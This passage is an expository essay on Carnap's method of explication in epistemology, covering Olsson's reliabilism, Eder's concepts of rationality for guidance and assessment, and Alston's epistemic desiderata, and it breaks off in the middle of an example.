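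More recently, the International Astronomical Union in 2006 defined a "planet" as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes this definition as largely unproblematic. It excludes Pluto but keeps the other eight planets, so the new concept is slightly less similar to the old one, but it gives astronomers a clear rule for classifying the objects like Pluto that they kept discovering.

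Carnap ranked simplicity last but gave no general rule for weighing the other requirements. He also didn't say how to count universal statements, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, trivial changes can turn one statement into infinitely many. For instance, if all fish have gills, then so do all fish in Norway and all fish in Peru. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, objects that science has aims besides finding laws, and that generalisations with exceptions can also help people predict and explain things. Brun (2016) notes that Carnap did not explain how to explicate a whole system of concepts. This matters in epistemology because anyone who thinks that knowledge requires justification cannot change one concept without affecting the other.

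### One word, several successors

Carnap thought that scientists used the word "probability" for two concepts, so it needed more than one replacement. One concept is how often something happens, such as the proportion of April days on which it rains, which people find out by observation. The other is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which he regarded as a matter of logic. Science needs both, so he saw no reason for their supporters to keep arguing with each other.

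Strictly speaking, these are two explicanda that share a word. But a single explicandum can also have several good explicata. For example, mathematicians often use ordered pairs, such as (1, 2), which differs from (2, 1). The philosopher W. V. O. Quine observed that an explicatum for "ordered pair" has to meet only one condition, which is that (x, y) is identical to (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. On this definition, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. Other definitions meet the condition equally well, and it would be pointless to ask which of them people had in mind all along.

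### Olsson's case for explication in epistemology

Erik Olsson thinks that philosophers should treat "knowledge" and "justification" as zoologists treated "fish". In *Reliabilism as Explicating Knowledge* (2012), he argues that scientific definitions of ordinary concepts are explications, so if philosophy is part of science, or closely related to it, philosophical definitions should be explications too. Philosophers who think their subject is very different from science will reject this argument, but Olsson also argues that explication avoids the paradox of analysis and the Gettier problem.

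Olsson (2017), in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism*, adds that explication has room for methods that seem to compete with it. Conceptual analysts and philosophers who survey ordinary speakers care mostly about similarity, while some logicians who study knowledge care only about Carnap's other criteria. Surveys can help clarify an explicandum, and logic can supply candidates to replace it. Olsson also thinks there may be two ordinary concepts of justification, one internalist and one externalist, in which case an epistemologist can explicate either without refuting the other. He compares this pluralism with a view Alston put forward in 1993.

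Olsson thinks some epistemologists already practise explication without calling it that. In a 1999 book about how societies produce and spread knowledge, Goldman used "knowledge" to mean simply true belief. He thought this was one ordinary sense of the word, but if he was wrong, he was willing to treat it as a technical term because it was the concept he needed.

The paradox of analysis is that no analysis of an existing concept seems able to be both correct and informative. Suppose a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. If "knowledge" and "justified true belief" have the same meaning, her proposal is correct but tells people who understand the words nothing new. If the meanings differ, the proposal is informative but wrong. Explication avoids this problem because the explicatum is supposed to differ in meaning from the explicandum. "Sodium chloride" does not mean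 what cooks mean by "salt", and chemists find it useful partly for that reason.

The paradox may not be a very strong reason to give up analysis, though. People can use a concept well without being able to say what it involves, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. A correct analysis could therefore surprise them, and Olsson himself accepts that a complex one could be enlightening in the way a mathematical theorem is. Explication also avoids the paradox only by no longer trying to say exactly what people meant, which led P. F. Strawson to object that it changes the subject.

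### Whether the Gettier problem goes away

In one of Gettier's examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true, and it is justified because he correctly inferred it from something he had good reason to believe. Yet most epistemologists think he doesn't know it. They have spent decades adding conditions to justified true belief, such as a ban on inferring from false premises, without agreeing on any of the resulting accounts of knowledge.

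Olsson argues that this problem can never seriously undermine an explication. Carnap required only that people can use the explicatum in most of the cases where they have used the explicandum, and Gettier cases are rare because they require both that a well-supported claim is false and that the conclusion drawn from it happens to be true, each of which is unlikely. Suppose that evidence as good as Smith's is misleading one time in twenty, and that a random guess about Brown's location is right one time in a hundred. If the two are independent, only one in 2,000 such inferences will produce a Gettier case.

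But some Gettier cases need only one unlikely event. Suppose Smith infers from his evidence about Jones that someone in his office owns a Ford. Jones doesn't, but a colleague whom Smith has never thought about does. If there is a four in five chance that some other colleague owns a Ford, Smith will be right by luck once in every 25 such inferences (1/20 × 4/5). That is still a small minority, so Olsson's conclusion about similarity holds, but it holds because the requirement is lenient. Many competing theories of knowledge agree about most everyday cases, so similarity on its own is little help in choosing between them.

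"Immune" is also stronger than the argument supports. Olsson accepts that a wrong verdict about Gettier cases counts against an explication and could, together with other failures, be grounds for rejecting it. But he argues that exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity can make up for it. He calls Gettier cases "the whales of epistemology", because they resemble knowledge in some ways and ignorance in others. Zoologists, he says, looked at the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of different ways of classifying whales, rather than consulting their intuitions.

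To see what those costs and benefits might be, consider reliabilism as a theory of knowledge. In its simplest form, it holds that people know something when they have a true belief that came from a reliable process. Olsson argues that this is a fruitful concept because it appears in at least three statistical laws. Compared with people who merely have a true belief, people with reliably formed true beliefs are more likely to:

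- gain further true beliefs in the future
- keep the true belief they have
- succeed when they act on it over time.

The first law holds because problems tend to recur. Someone who solves a problem by one method will often meet a similar problem later, still have the method, and use it again. If the method is reliable, the new answer will probably be true as well.

These laws also provide a way to test whether Gettier cases matter. Smith's true belief is fragile, because if he learns that Jones's Ford is rented he will probably give it up, even though Brown is still in Barcelona. If a theory excluded such beliefs from knowledge, the connection between knowledge and lasting true belief would presumably be stronger. But the theory would need an extra clause, which would make it less simple, and the gain might be small if the cases are rare. This is a question about fruitfulness, and we can't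 settle it by appealing to similarity. Olsson's laws only compare probabilities, so a few exceptions don't refute them, although one would refute a strictly universal law. The whale comparison could even support Gettier's side. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish because they could then say more about fish, and epistemologists might exclude Gettier cases from knowledge for the same reason.

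Olsson also questions whether reliabilism and ordinary usage conflict in these cases. Henry looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing barn façades. Whether his belief came from a reliable process depends on whether the process is described as "seeing" or "seeing in deceptive circumstances", and reliabilism does not determine which description to use. When Swain and colleagues gave people a case like this in 2008, most said that the person in it knew she was looking at a barn.

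This defence makes reliabilism look less exact. Any process belongs to many types, and some may be more reliable than others. Olsson's example is someone who forms a belief by reading *The Economist*, which is probably a reliable process, although reading in general probably isn't. He replies that an explication must state the conditions for knowledge but needn't supply a method for checking whether they hold. He also cites experiments by Martin Jönsson, who found that people tend to classify such processes in the same way even when nobody suggests a classification. That agreement helps with similarity, but exactness seems to require a rule for choosing the type, since without one the theory may not determine whether a given person knows.

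His conjecture that no other theory supports true empirical laws to the same degree is also tentative, and he says that evidentialism, among others, needs a closer look. An evidentialist could propose, as an empirical law, that people are less likely to abandon a belief when it fits their evidence.

The same reasoning affects the dispute about justification. Olsson leaves BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, for future work, but Norman and the envatted Vicki are at least as unusual as Smith. An explication of "justified" could therefore count their beliefs as justified or unjustified and still be similar enough to the ordinary concept. Internalists and externalists would then have to say what inquirers gain by calling Vicki's beliefs justified, and her case could no longer refute reliabilism on its own. Carnap's idea of fruitfulness is little help to them here because it leaves out evaluative concepts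 such as justification, though Olsson thinks it can be broadened.

### Kornblith and Williamson

Olsson has since tried to fit two other approaches into Carnap's framework. Kornblith, who thinks that knowledge is a natural kind, says that epistemologists should study knowledge itself and not the concept. Olsson thinks this makes little difference, because if knowledge matters to the science of animal behaviour, then the concept of knowledge will be fruitful in that science. Goldman had objected that there are many natural kinds, and that Kornblith cannot say which of them is knowledge without analysing the concept. Kornblith replied that a chemist who wants to know what acids have in common needs only a rough idea of which samples to test. Olsson points out that Carnap's informal first step provides this kind of rough idea.

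Williamson's account of knowledge is harder to fit into Carnap's method. Williamson holds that nobody can define knowledge in terms of belief, and he characterises it instead by a few rules. For example, if someone sees or remembers that it rained, they know that it rained. Carnap allowed rules of use that are not definitions, so his method can include these. But Williamson also uses knowledge to explain what evidence is and when people should assert things. These connections are not empirical laws, so Olsson has to broaden Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness to include them.

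Olsson finds no way to accommodate Williamson's argument from the Gettier problem. Williamson takes the failure of so many definitions as a reason to stop trying to define knowledge. For an explicationist this is an overreaction, because those definitions failed only a test of similarity. Olsson adds that Williamson is more flexible about other concepts, since his account of how probable something is on a person's evidence departs from ordinary thinking for the sake of mathematical simplicity. Olsson sees no good reason to forbid the same departure for knowledge. Williamson could answer that knowledge is more basic than evidence and so deserves more faithful treatment, but then he would be assuming the view his argument is supposed to support.

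## Explicating rationality for guidance and for assessment

Carnap tied fruitfulness to laws and theorems, so epistemologists have to adapt his test before applying it to "rational", a word for judging beliefs. In 2021 Anna-Maria Eder proposed a way to do this. She explains how to explicate rationality, without defining it herself, and argues that the right result depends on what a theory of rationality is for. At this level of generality she treats epistemic rationality and epistemic justification as the same thing.

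Eder has two reasons for thinking conceptual analysis unsuitable. By analysis she means Strawson's kind, which takes a concept from ordinary language and looks for a definition with the same meaning. One reason is that this works only if the concept is already exact enough for the philosopher's purposes. She takes the long disputes between evidentialists and reliabilists as a sign that the concept of rationality is not exact enough, though she admits that this evidence is not decisive, since people can also disagree about exact concepts.

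Her other reason is that epistemic rationality isn't an ordinary concept. She cites John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley's remark that "justified belief" is "a phrase from philosophy classrooms". Cohen would say the same of "epistemically justified" but not of "rational". If Eder is right and only philosophers have the concept, explication also faces a difficulty, because the new concept has to resemble the old one, and philosophers dispute how the old one applies.

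Eder adds that her method should interest people who reject both reasons. This seems right, because someone who thinks "rational" is a clear, everyday word can still ask whether a different concept would be more useful for some purpose.

She asks only what it is for a person to be epistemically rational in believing a particular proposition at a particular time. This leaves out actions, degrees of confidence and whole systems of belief. She also postpones the distinction between having good grounds and using them.

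### Three minimal conditions

Eder follows Quine in holding that an explicatum must have some minimal similarity to the concept it replaces. Without it, the philosopher has just dropped one concept and introduced an unrelated one. She proposes three conditions that most epistemologists already accept in some form:

- Truth-indicativity: if it is rational for a person to believe something, then something in her epistemic background makes it probable, perhaps highly probable.
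- Exclusivity: if it is rational for a person to believe something, then it is not rational for her to believe its negation.
- Normativity: if it is rational for a person to believe something, then believing it is, other things being equal, in some way good, permitted or obligatory.

Truth-indicativity excludes beliefs that people hold only for comfort. It is neutral between the main theories because Eder does not specify what kind of probability is involved, or whether a person's "epistemic background" includes facts outside her mind. Evidentialists can say that her evidence makes the belief probable, and reliabilists can say that the process that produced it does.

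Exclusivity applies to one person at a time, so it leaves open whether two people with the same evidence could rationally disagree. It also allows one person to have some reason to believe each side, as jurors often do, as long as it isn't rational overall for her to believe both.

A theory can satisfy the Normativity condition just by implying that rational beliefs are permitted or that they are good. The goodness need not be specifically epistemic, so even philosophers who think that all normativity is practical or moral can accept the condition.

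### General norms and evaluations in place of laws

Eder adapts Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness by asking why Carnap cared about laws. Scientists propose empirical theories to describe the world correctly, and laws help them do this. Joshua Shepherd and James Justus had already suggested in 2015 that how fruitful a normative concept is depends on its purpose. Eder focuses on two purposes epistemologists often have in mind: guiding people as they form or keep beliefs, and assessing those beliefs.

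A concept meant for guidance is fruitful if it helps people state general norms about what they ought to, may or must not believe. For example, a norm might permit people to believe whatever their total evidence supports. A concept meant for assessment is fruitful if it helps people state general evaluations, such as that it is ideal to believe all truths and no falsehoods. Further principles would connect the concept to these norms and evaluations, such as the principle that people may believe whatever it is rational for them to believe.

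Eder adds that the norms and evaluations must be acceptable. This requirement matters because a careless concept of rationality could yield as many general norms as a careful one. Chemists can test a proposed law about sodium chloride, but to find out whether norms are acceptable, people have to ask whether following them would serve the purpose they have in mind.

### Four ways to understand guidance

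Eder assumes that a norm can guide someone to a belief only if that person can, at least in principle, form the belief. She then considers four interpretations of "can".

The non-violation conception requires only that forming the belief be logically or metaphysically possible. People could then count as guided by a norm when they comply with it by luck. But a student who guesses the right answer in an algebra exam has not been guided by the rules of algebra. Eder wants a conception on which people actually follow the norm.

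The intellectualist conception of guidance requires people to think about the norm and deliberately form the belief it recommends. Critics of guidance often assume this conception when they argue that norms can't guide beliefs because people don't have direct voluntary control over what they believe. Someone who looks out at a dry street, for example, can't simply decide to believe that it is raining. Eder thinks this argument may succeed against the intellectualist conception, but that other conceptions don't require such control.

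Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, raised a different objection to the intellectualist conception. If people had to consult a norm before forming any justified belief, they would first need justified beliefs about what the norm is and whether it applies. To form those beliefs, they would have to consult more norms, and so on without end.

On Wolfgang Spohn's loosely regulative conception, a norm can guide people even if they can only try to follow it or come closer to doing so. He accepts the norm of believing only truths, and as many as possible, even if people have no method for finding truths. Eder objects that nearly anything would then count as guidance, since even a coma patient might be doing her best to believe every logical truth.

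It also leads to conflicts. Hughes, in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, describes thieves who steal what they think is a Brueghel, not knowing that the police have replaced it with an identical-looking replica. Their evidence supports the belief that they have a Brueghel, but the belief is false. If they ought to follow their evidence and also ought to believe only truths, they will violate one of these norms whatever they do. Hughes accepts that people can face such epistemic dilemmas. Eder would avoid the dilemma by treating true belief as an ideal for assessing beliefs and keeping "ought" for norms that people have some method of satisfying. On this view, thieves who follow their evidence do what they ought to do, although their belief falls short of the ideal.

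Eder adopts Pollock's internalization conception. Someone learning to ride a bicycle may be told to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right. Later she does it without thinking, but the norm still guides her. Pollock thinks that reasoning works in much the same way, although people may be born with some of its norms. He recalls a friend who drove to Albuquerque and ran into a snowstorm. When he wondered whether she had taken a coat, he thought that she must have, and then realised that this was wishful thinking. He argues that norms must guide people while they are reasoning, because people who only checked their reasoning afterwards might use more wishful thinking to approve it.

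This conception requires more than luck but does not require voluntary control over beliefs. It also allows that people who know how to reason can still reason badly, even most of the time on certain kinds of problem, as long as they could in principle discover and correct their errors. Eder makes the conception slightly more permissive than she thinks Pollock might, by also counting a norm as internalized if someone has internalized another norm that helps them satisfy it.

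### Why a guiding theory cannot be reliabilist

Pollock's bicycle example also suggests a limit on which conditions norms can include. A cyclist's nervous system has no direct access to whether the bicycle is leaning. It responds to balance sensations from her inner ear, or to her belief that the bicycle is leaning. Pollock argues that reliability is inaccessible in the same way. People can learn to make an inference only when they think it is reliable, but not to make it only when it really is reliable.

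Eder uses this idea to reach a conclusion about reliabilism:

1. A theory of rationality guides people by implying norms that they can follow.
2. People can follow a norm only if they have direct access to every factor it mentions.
3. People do not have direct access to whether a belief-forming process is reliable.
4. So a theory intended to guide people cannot be reliabilist.

People can still use evidence about reliability. Someone who discovers that she misjudges colours in dim light should stop trusting her colour vision there, and someone who discovers that she is a reliable clairvoyant can start trusting her visions. Pollock thinks the existing norms already require both people to take account of what they discover.

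Assessment is less restricted than guidance, because someone can judge that a belief is bad even if the believer could not have done better. Eder allows that a teacher might grade a student's mathematical beliefs relative to the student's ability. But she assumes there is also a common scale, on which an expert's beliefs rate higher than the student's.

When people assess a belief, the information they can use depends on whose point of view they take. Someone reviewing her own beliefs from the inside can use only what is accessible to her, so Eder thinks that this kind of assessment can't be reliabilist either. But someone assessing another person's belief may know things that the believer doesn't, such as how often the believer has been wrong before. The theory for this second kind of assessment can be reliabilist, evidentialist or something else.

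Pollock gave this kind of assessment only a minor role. He thought that it was useful for practical decisions, such as which scientist to hire, but that epistemology is about what to believe. Eder replies that the two are hard to separate. Scientists rely on one another's results, and whether a scientist should change her mind when a colleague disagrees may depend on how reliable the colleague has been.

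Jacobson (1997), in *Externalism and action-guiding epistemic norms*, objected that some externalist theories are not intended to guide anyone, and that Pollock gave no good reason to think that guiding norms must be internalist. Eder's distinction between rationality for guidance and for assessment accommodates the first point, but the second still threatens her conclusion about guidance.

### Two concepts as an illustration

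The following concepts are made up for illustration, and Eder proposes neither of them.

- Concept G, for guidance: it is rational for a person to believe something if and only if it has a probability of at least 0.9 on the evidence accessible to her.
- Concept A, for assessment: it is rational for a person to believe something if and only if her belief comes from a process that is right at least 90 per cent of the time in her circumstances.

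Norma and the envatted Vicki both believe that there is a tree in front of them. Suppose that each has access only to how things seem to her and what she remembers, and that this evidence makes it 98 per cent probable that the tree is there. Both beliefs are then rational by concept G, but only Norma's is rational by concept A, because Vicki's experiences nearly always mislead her.

Suppose Norman believes that the President is in New York because of his clairvoyance, and his only relevant evidence is that the President spends about ten days a year there. On that evidence the probability is about 3 per cent, so his belief is not rational by concept G, but it is rational by concept A because his clairvoyance is completely reliable. If he then checks 200 of his earlier visions against newspaper reports and finds them all correct, this new evidence makes his belief rational by concept G too.

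| Believer | Concept G | Concept A |
|---|---|---|
| Norma | Rational | Rational |
| Vicki | Rational | Not rational |
| Norman, before checking his visions | Not rational | Rational |
| Norman, after checking his visions | Rational | Rational |

Both concepts satisfy truth-indicativity, since the evidence or the process makes the belief probable. They can also satisfy normativity, if people are permitted to hold beliefs that qualify under concept G and it is good to hold beliefs that qualify under concept A.

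Concept G satisfies exclusivity because the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1:

P(p) + P(not-p) = 1

If P(p) is at least 0.9, then P(not-p) is at most 0.1, so p and not-p can't both meet the threshold. Any threshold above 0.5 would have the same effect.

Concept A does not satisfy exclusivity as it stands. Suppose someone can use two processes to answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90 times. The processes disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 20 questions, and on exactly 20 if they make their mistakes on different questions. On each of those 20 questions, a belief in either answer would come from a process that is right 90 per cent of the time, so both beliefs would satisfy concept A.

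The simplest solution is to add a clause that a belief is not rational if another equally reliable process available to the person supports the opposite answer. Goldman's theory already has a similar clause about other available processes. The clause can also make concept A more useful. In the example, it removes the 20 disputed questions, and both processes are right about the remaining 80. If the processes instead make mistakes independently, they agree on about 82 questions and are both right about 81 of those, so nearly 99 per cent of the beliefs that pass are true. But if they make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the clause makes no difference.

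A person can satisfy exclusivity and still hold beliefs that can't all be true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so by concept G it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs are jointly inconsistent, but no two of them are a proposition and its negation, so they satisfy exclusivity.

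Concept G also does not allow people to combine all these beliefs into one. The probability that the first 100 tickets will all lose is exactly 0.9, so it is rational to believe that they will. With 101 tickets, the probability falls to 0.899, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold would not remove the inconsistency, because a large enough lottery would bring it back for any threshold below 1. Eder knows that her condition allows inconsistent beliefs, and she says that philosophers may add further conditions. Someone who uses beliefs as premises in long arguments might want to ban inconsistent sets, but the inconsistency may not bother people who only want each belief to be probable.

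### Whether evidence is accessible enough

Eder's conclusion about reliabilism depends on her claim that people can follow a norm only if they have direct access to everything it mentions. Williamson has argued that there are hardly any conditions we can always know we are in. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, explains Williamson's argument with the example of someone who only just feels cold and correctly believes that she does. If she were slightly warmer, she would no longer feel cold. But people's dispositions to form beliefs are not perfectly fine-grained, so she would still believe that she did. If knowledge has to be safe from errors like this, she feels cold without knowing it.

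The argument applies to concept G too. Suppose a detective's evidence makes it 0.901 probable that the butler is guilty. She cannot tell 0.901 from 0.899, so even if she correctly believes that her evidence meets the threshold, she doesn't know that it does. Srinivasan draws the same conclusion about any norm that requires people to believe what is probable on their evidence. If a norm can guide people only when they are always in a position to know what it permits, concept G can't guide anyone either.

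Some philosophers reject Williamson's argument. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) argues that Williamson uses the wrong safety principle, and that the correct one may allow that people can always know some of their own mental states. Smithies also defends that kind of access. In *Are We Luminous*, Srinivasan replies that the argument needs only an empirical assumption about how creatures like us form beliefs. She adds that, even after careful introspection, she often can't tell how probable something is on her evidence. Many people will recognise this experience, so it would be risky to defend concept G by assuming that Williamson is wrong.

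Pollock's account suggests a better reply. Williamson's argument is about knowledge, but Pollock requires only what he calls "non-epistemic access". A cyclist's nervous system responds to her balance sensations without her first forming a belief about them, let alone knowing that she has them. A person's reasoning could respond to her evidence in the same way. Near the threshold she will sometimes respond wrongly, but Pollock's account allows that people who know how to reason can make mistakes.

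Srinivasan also doubts that guidance, in the ordinary sense, requires people to always know what a norm demands. She imagines a host who is supposed to set one more place at the Passover table than there will be guests. The host can usually follow this rule, even though a guest may not turn up or a stranger may arrive.

This reply helps concept G against Williamson, but Pollock's own test still poses a problem. Pollock considered a very similar rule, that a belief is justified if and only if it is sufficiently probable, and rejected it as a guide because reasoning can respond directly to something looking red, but not to an objective probability. The degree of confidence that someone rationally ought to have, given everything else she believes, is no more accessible, because it is immensely difficult to work out. Pollock thinks that guiding norms have to be much more specific. For example,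 a norm might permit people to believe that something is red if it looks red and they have no reason to think otherwise.

Eder could reply that people internalize concept G indirectly, by internalizing specific norms that help them satisfy it. But a reliabilist can say the same. Suppose people internalize a norm against judging colours when their surroundings look dim. They can respond directly to how dim things look, and by doing so they will use more reliable processes. Eder could block this move by requiring that people have direct access to every factor mentioned in the original norm. But if Pollock is right about probability, this requirement would exclude concept G as well.

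This fits a pattern Hughes finds in arguments about guidance. He argues that demanding conceptions of guidance rule out every theory, while weaker ones rule out no sane theory. An internalist might make the weaker claim that people can follow norms of rationality more often than norms about truth or reliability. Hughes is sceptical of this too, because psychologists have found that people often can't detect their own biases by introspection. Someone who gives too much weight to evidence for her favourite theory may find nothing wrong when she reflects on her belief. Hughes adds that the most general norms of belief apply to every possible thinker, including people with far worse biases than ours, so it is hard to see how anyone could count how often a theory guides people.

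The point about all possible thinkers is weaker against Eder than against philosophers who seek the most general norms. If a concept is meant to help human inquirers, its designer can reasonably focus on them. But people have many hidden biases, and concept G won't help them if they misjudge how strong their evidence is.

It would therefore be better to treat the difference between the concepts as a matter of degree. Srinivasan points out that people can often tell that their perceptual beliefs come from a reliable process, so a reliabilist norm can be quite usable for them. The difference is much larger for Vicki. She cannot notice that her senses have failed, but she can respond to how things seem to her, even if she makes mistakes in borderline cases. Concepts based on accessible evidence are more useful for guidance in cases like hers, but this does not show that a theory for guidance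 can never mention reliability.

Both concepts may also be of little help in everyday life. Fantl (2023), in *Guidance and mainstream epistemology*, discusses Mark Webb's complaint that the principles of traditional epistemology "are of no use in helping people in their ordinary epistemic practices". Fantl thinks a certain form of traditional epistemology can provide guidance. But someone deciding whether to believe a news report would probably get more help from specific advice about sources than from being told to reach a probability of 0.9.

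### Two concepts of rationality, or one

Concepts G and A might be two concepts of rationality, or concept A might be a different kind of evaluation. Pollock's view suggests the second. He imagines Helen, who has good evidence that her father is Jack the Ripper but would be crushed if she believed it. Epistemically, she should believe it, but prudentially, she should not, and Pollock thinks it makes no sense to ask what she should do without saying which "should" is meant. He says the same about conflicts between internalist and externalist norms, because those norms do different jobs. But he uses "epistemic justification" for the guiding job, so for him concept A would not be a concept of justification.

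Eder's approach suggests the first answer, because concept A satisfies all three of her conditions once it has the extra clause. But her conditions are only necessary, so satisfying them doesn't show that something is a concept of rationality. On most accounts of knowledge, the concept of knowledge also satisfies them. Someone who knows a proposition has something that makes it probable. Nobody can know both a proposition and its negation, because one of them is false, and it is good to believe what one knows. Yet most epistemologists think that a false belief can be rational, so knowledge is not a good candidate for what "rational" means.

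An internalist might add the condition that people with the same experiences and memories are equally rational. This condition would immediately exclude concept A, but reliabilists about rationality would have no reason to accept it.

Hughes argues that rationality doesn't depend only on what the believer can detect. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love. They aren't to blame for this belief, but it is still deeply irrational. Hughes thinks that biases the believer can't detect can also make beliefs irrational. *Non-ideal epistemic rationality* (2024) develops a broadly reliabilist theory of one kind of rationality.

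But these examples do not support concept A in particular. Delusions and biases are faults in how someone thinks, whereas there is nothing wrong with how Vicki thinks. Hughes himself says that a person in her position has rational false beliefs, because her mind is working well in an uncooperative environment. Concept A counts the environment against her, so it fits "rational" poorly. It may better fit "justified", which several reliabilists already distinguish from "rational". Eder suggests that her pluralism may have room for this distinction.

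Using one word for both concepts could also cause practical problems. If someone tells Norman that his belief is rational, meaning only that his clairvoyance is reliable, he may conclude that he was entitled to trust a vision he had no reason to trust. Different labels would make this mistake less likely.

### Kopec's plurality of goals

In *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, Kopec (2018) is a pluralist about rationality itself. He holds that epistemic rationality is a kind of practical rationality, in which people pursue epistemic goals. These goals can be the believer's own, whereas the purposes that matter for Eder are those of the people who design a theory. Eder leaves open whether rational belief is itself a means to a goal.

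These goals may differ. Kopec notes that for many decades after scientists rejected the geocentric theory as false, it still gave more accurate predictions than its rival. Someone who wanted accurate predictions could therefore have had reason to treat the theory differently from someone who wanted the truth. Kopec also distinguishes the goals a person has from the goals worth having, and how the world looks to her from how it really is. Since concepts G and A are both concerned with truth, they would differ mainly in whether they consider how the world looks to her or how it really is.

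In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker argues that theories that base what people ought to believe on the value of reaching certain goals often approve implausible trade-offs. In Cohen's ouija-board bargain, for example, someone who wants as many true beliefs as possible might have to accept a few groundless ones to get them. Kopec replies that some versions of the view escape Berker's cases. The bargain does not threaten concept G, because the benefits of believing what the board spells out do not make it more probable.

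Kopec's pluralism also has to account for people with strange goals. He considers someone whose goals for her beliefs are so unusual that she serves them best by committing the gambler's fallacy, for example by expecting a win because she has just had a run of losses. She may be rational relative to her own goals, but not relative to goals worth having. By concept G, her belief is irrational whatever her goals are, because a run of losses in a fair game does not make a win more probable.

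## Giving up the search for one concept of justification

Eder keeps the word "rational" and allows different concepts of it for different purposes. William Alston instead wanted epistemologists to stop asking which beliefs are justified. In *Epistemic Desiderata* (1993), he argued that there is no single thing called "epistemic justification" for them to disagree about. He proposed that they study, one by one, the features that make a belief better for someone who wants to gain truth and avoid error. He called these features epistemic desiderata and defended the proposal at length in his 2005 book *Beyond "Justification"*.

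Alston wanted to keep the concept of knowledge, because he thought that even before they have a theory of it, people share a much clearer idea of knowledge than of justification or rationality. He also thought that most of what epistemologists had learned about justification would still stand under another heading.

### What the two sides agree on

Alston began with conditions that some epistemologists require for justification and others do not. One is that a person must base her belief on her good grounds, not just have them. Philosophers who reject this as a condition on justification usually accept it as a condition on knowledge, so they clearly think it is good to meet. Philosophers who deny that justified beliefs must be likely to be true would still like their beliefs to be likely to be true. They usually object to the requirement only because nobody can check by reflection whether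 a belief meets it. Alston found the same agreement that it is good to be able to identify one's grounds by reflection, to know that they are good, and to have beliefs that form a coherent system.

He also thought it trivially good to fulfil any intellectual duties one has, such as a duty to look for more evidence or to become less gullible. But he denied that anyone has a duty to believe a particular claim, because people can't believe things at will.

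The dispute is therefore about which of these good things a belief needs to count as justified. Two people who agree that speed, comfort and safety are all good in a car can sensibly disagree about which of them a car needs to pass its annual inspection, and they can settle the question by looking up the rules. Alston argued that epistemologists have nothing similar to look up.

### Three attempts at a neutral description

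If epistemologists are arguing about one thing, we should be able to say what it is without taking sides. Alston considered three ways to do this.

One proposal is that a justified belief is desirable with respect to gaining truth and avoiding error. Alston accepted this, but it doesn't single out justification. Truth is the most desirable feature of this kind, yet false beliefs can be justified. All the disputed conditions are also desirable in this way.

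Another is to say that justification is whatever turns true belief into knowledge. Gettier cases are a problem for this, as Cohen also pointed out, but Alston was more optimistic than Cohen about a repair. Epistemologists can ask what has to be added to a true belief to make it knowledge when no Gettier-style luck is involved. Alston thought this was a good question to which theorists could give genuinely competing answers, but he doubted that it was about justification. Suppose someone convinced Roderick Chisholm, a leading internalist, that the answer is reliability. Alston predicted that Chisholm would decide he had been wrong to think that justification turns true belief into knowledge, rather than conclude that justification is reliability.

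This prediction is plausible, but it can also be used against Alston. If Chisholm could tell that reliability isn't justification, he must have had some other idea of what justification is. Alston still has to show that reliabilists don't share that idea.

The remaining option is to use examples. People learn the word "dog" from particular dogs, without a definition, and perhaps philosophers learn "justified belief" in the same way. Alston accepted that nearly everyone agrees about many examples, but philosophers apply the word differently to new cases. BonJour thought it obvious that the belief of Norman, the clairvoyant, is unjustified, while some reliabilists think it obvious that it is justified. Alston concluded that people who differ in this way have different concepts.

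That conclusion is too quick. Two children who learned "dog" from the same spaniels and terriers might disagree about whether a fox is a dog, but one of them would be wrong, because foxes lack something that dogs have in common. Alston's argument works better if the agreed examples of justified belief share several features that "justified" could refer to. An ordinary belief about what is on the table, for example, fits the evidence, comes from a reliable process and survives reflection. People could therefore learn the word from the same examples and attach it to different features.

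The history of the word makes this more likely. Alston thought that epistemologists borrowed "justified" from talk about actions, where, for example, a homeowner is justified in charging someone for damage to his pavement if the relevant rules permit it. He thought this meaning doesn't carry over to beliefs, because people don't choose them, and that epistemologists had relied on other ideas instead. Some thought mainly of having adequate grounds, some of what appears true as far as one can tell, and others of being in a good position to get the truth.

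Alston noticed more than one of these ideas in his own reaction to the demon case. He found it plausible that victims like Vicki have justified beliefs, since they have the same grounds as everyone else. But he also found it plausible that they don't, since truth is the goal of believing and they are "failing miserably" to reach it. He took this as a sign that "justification" referred to two desiderata.

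Feeling torn is weak evidence for this. Someone who can help a friend only by breaking a promise may feel torn about which action is right, even though "right" has the same meaning throughout. But that person still has to decide what to do after listing all the considerations. In Vicki's case, once we have said that she responds sensibly to how things seem and that her experiences mislead her, it is less clear what is left to decide.

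### A profile instead of a verdict

The 1993 list has five main desiderata for an individual belief:

- The person has adequate grounds for it.
- She bases it on adequate grounds.
- She formed it in a reliable way.
- She can tell by reflection what her grounds are, and perhaps whether they are adequate.
- She knows that her grounds are adequate.

"Adequate" can mean that the grounds in fact make the belief likely to be true. It can also mean, following an idea of Richard Foley's, that the person would judge the belief likely to be true on those grounds if she reflected well enough. Alston thought that grounds of Foley's kind were clearly less valuable to someone who wants the truth, but he still saw some value in them because they may be the best that anyone can get from reflection alone.

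One of Alston's examples is his belief that his wife is not at home. Here are three versions of a similar belief, the second of which is not in Alston's paper:

- Driveway: A man believes that his wife is out because her car is not in the driveway. He knows that she drives nearly everywhere.
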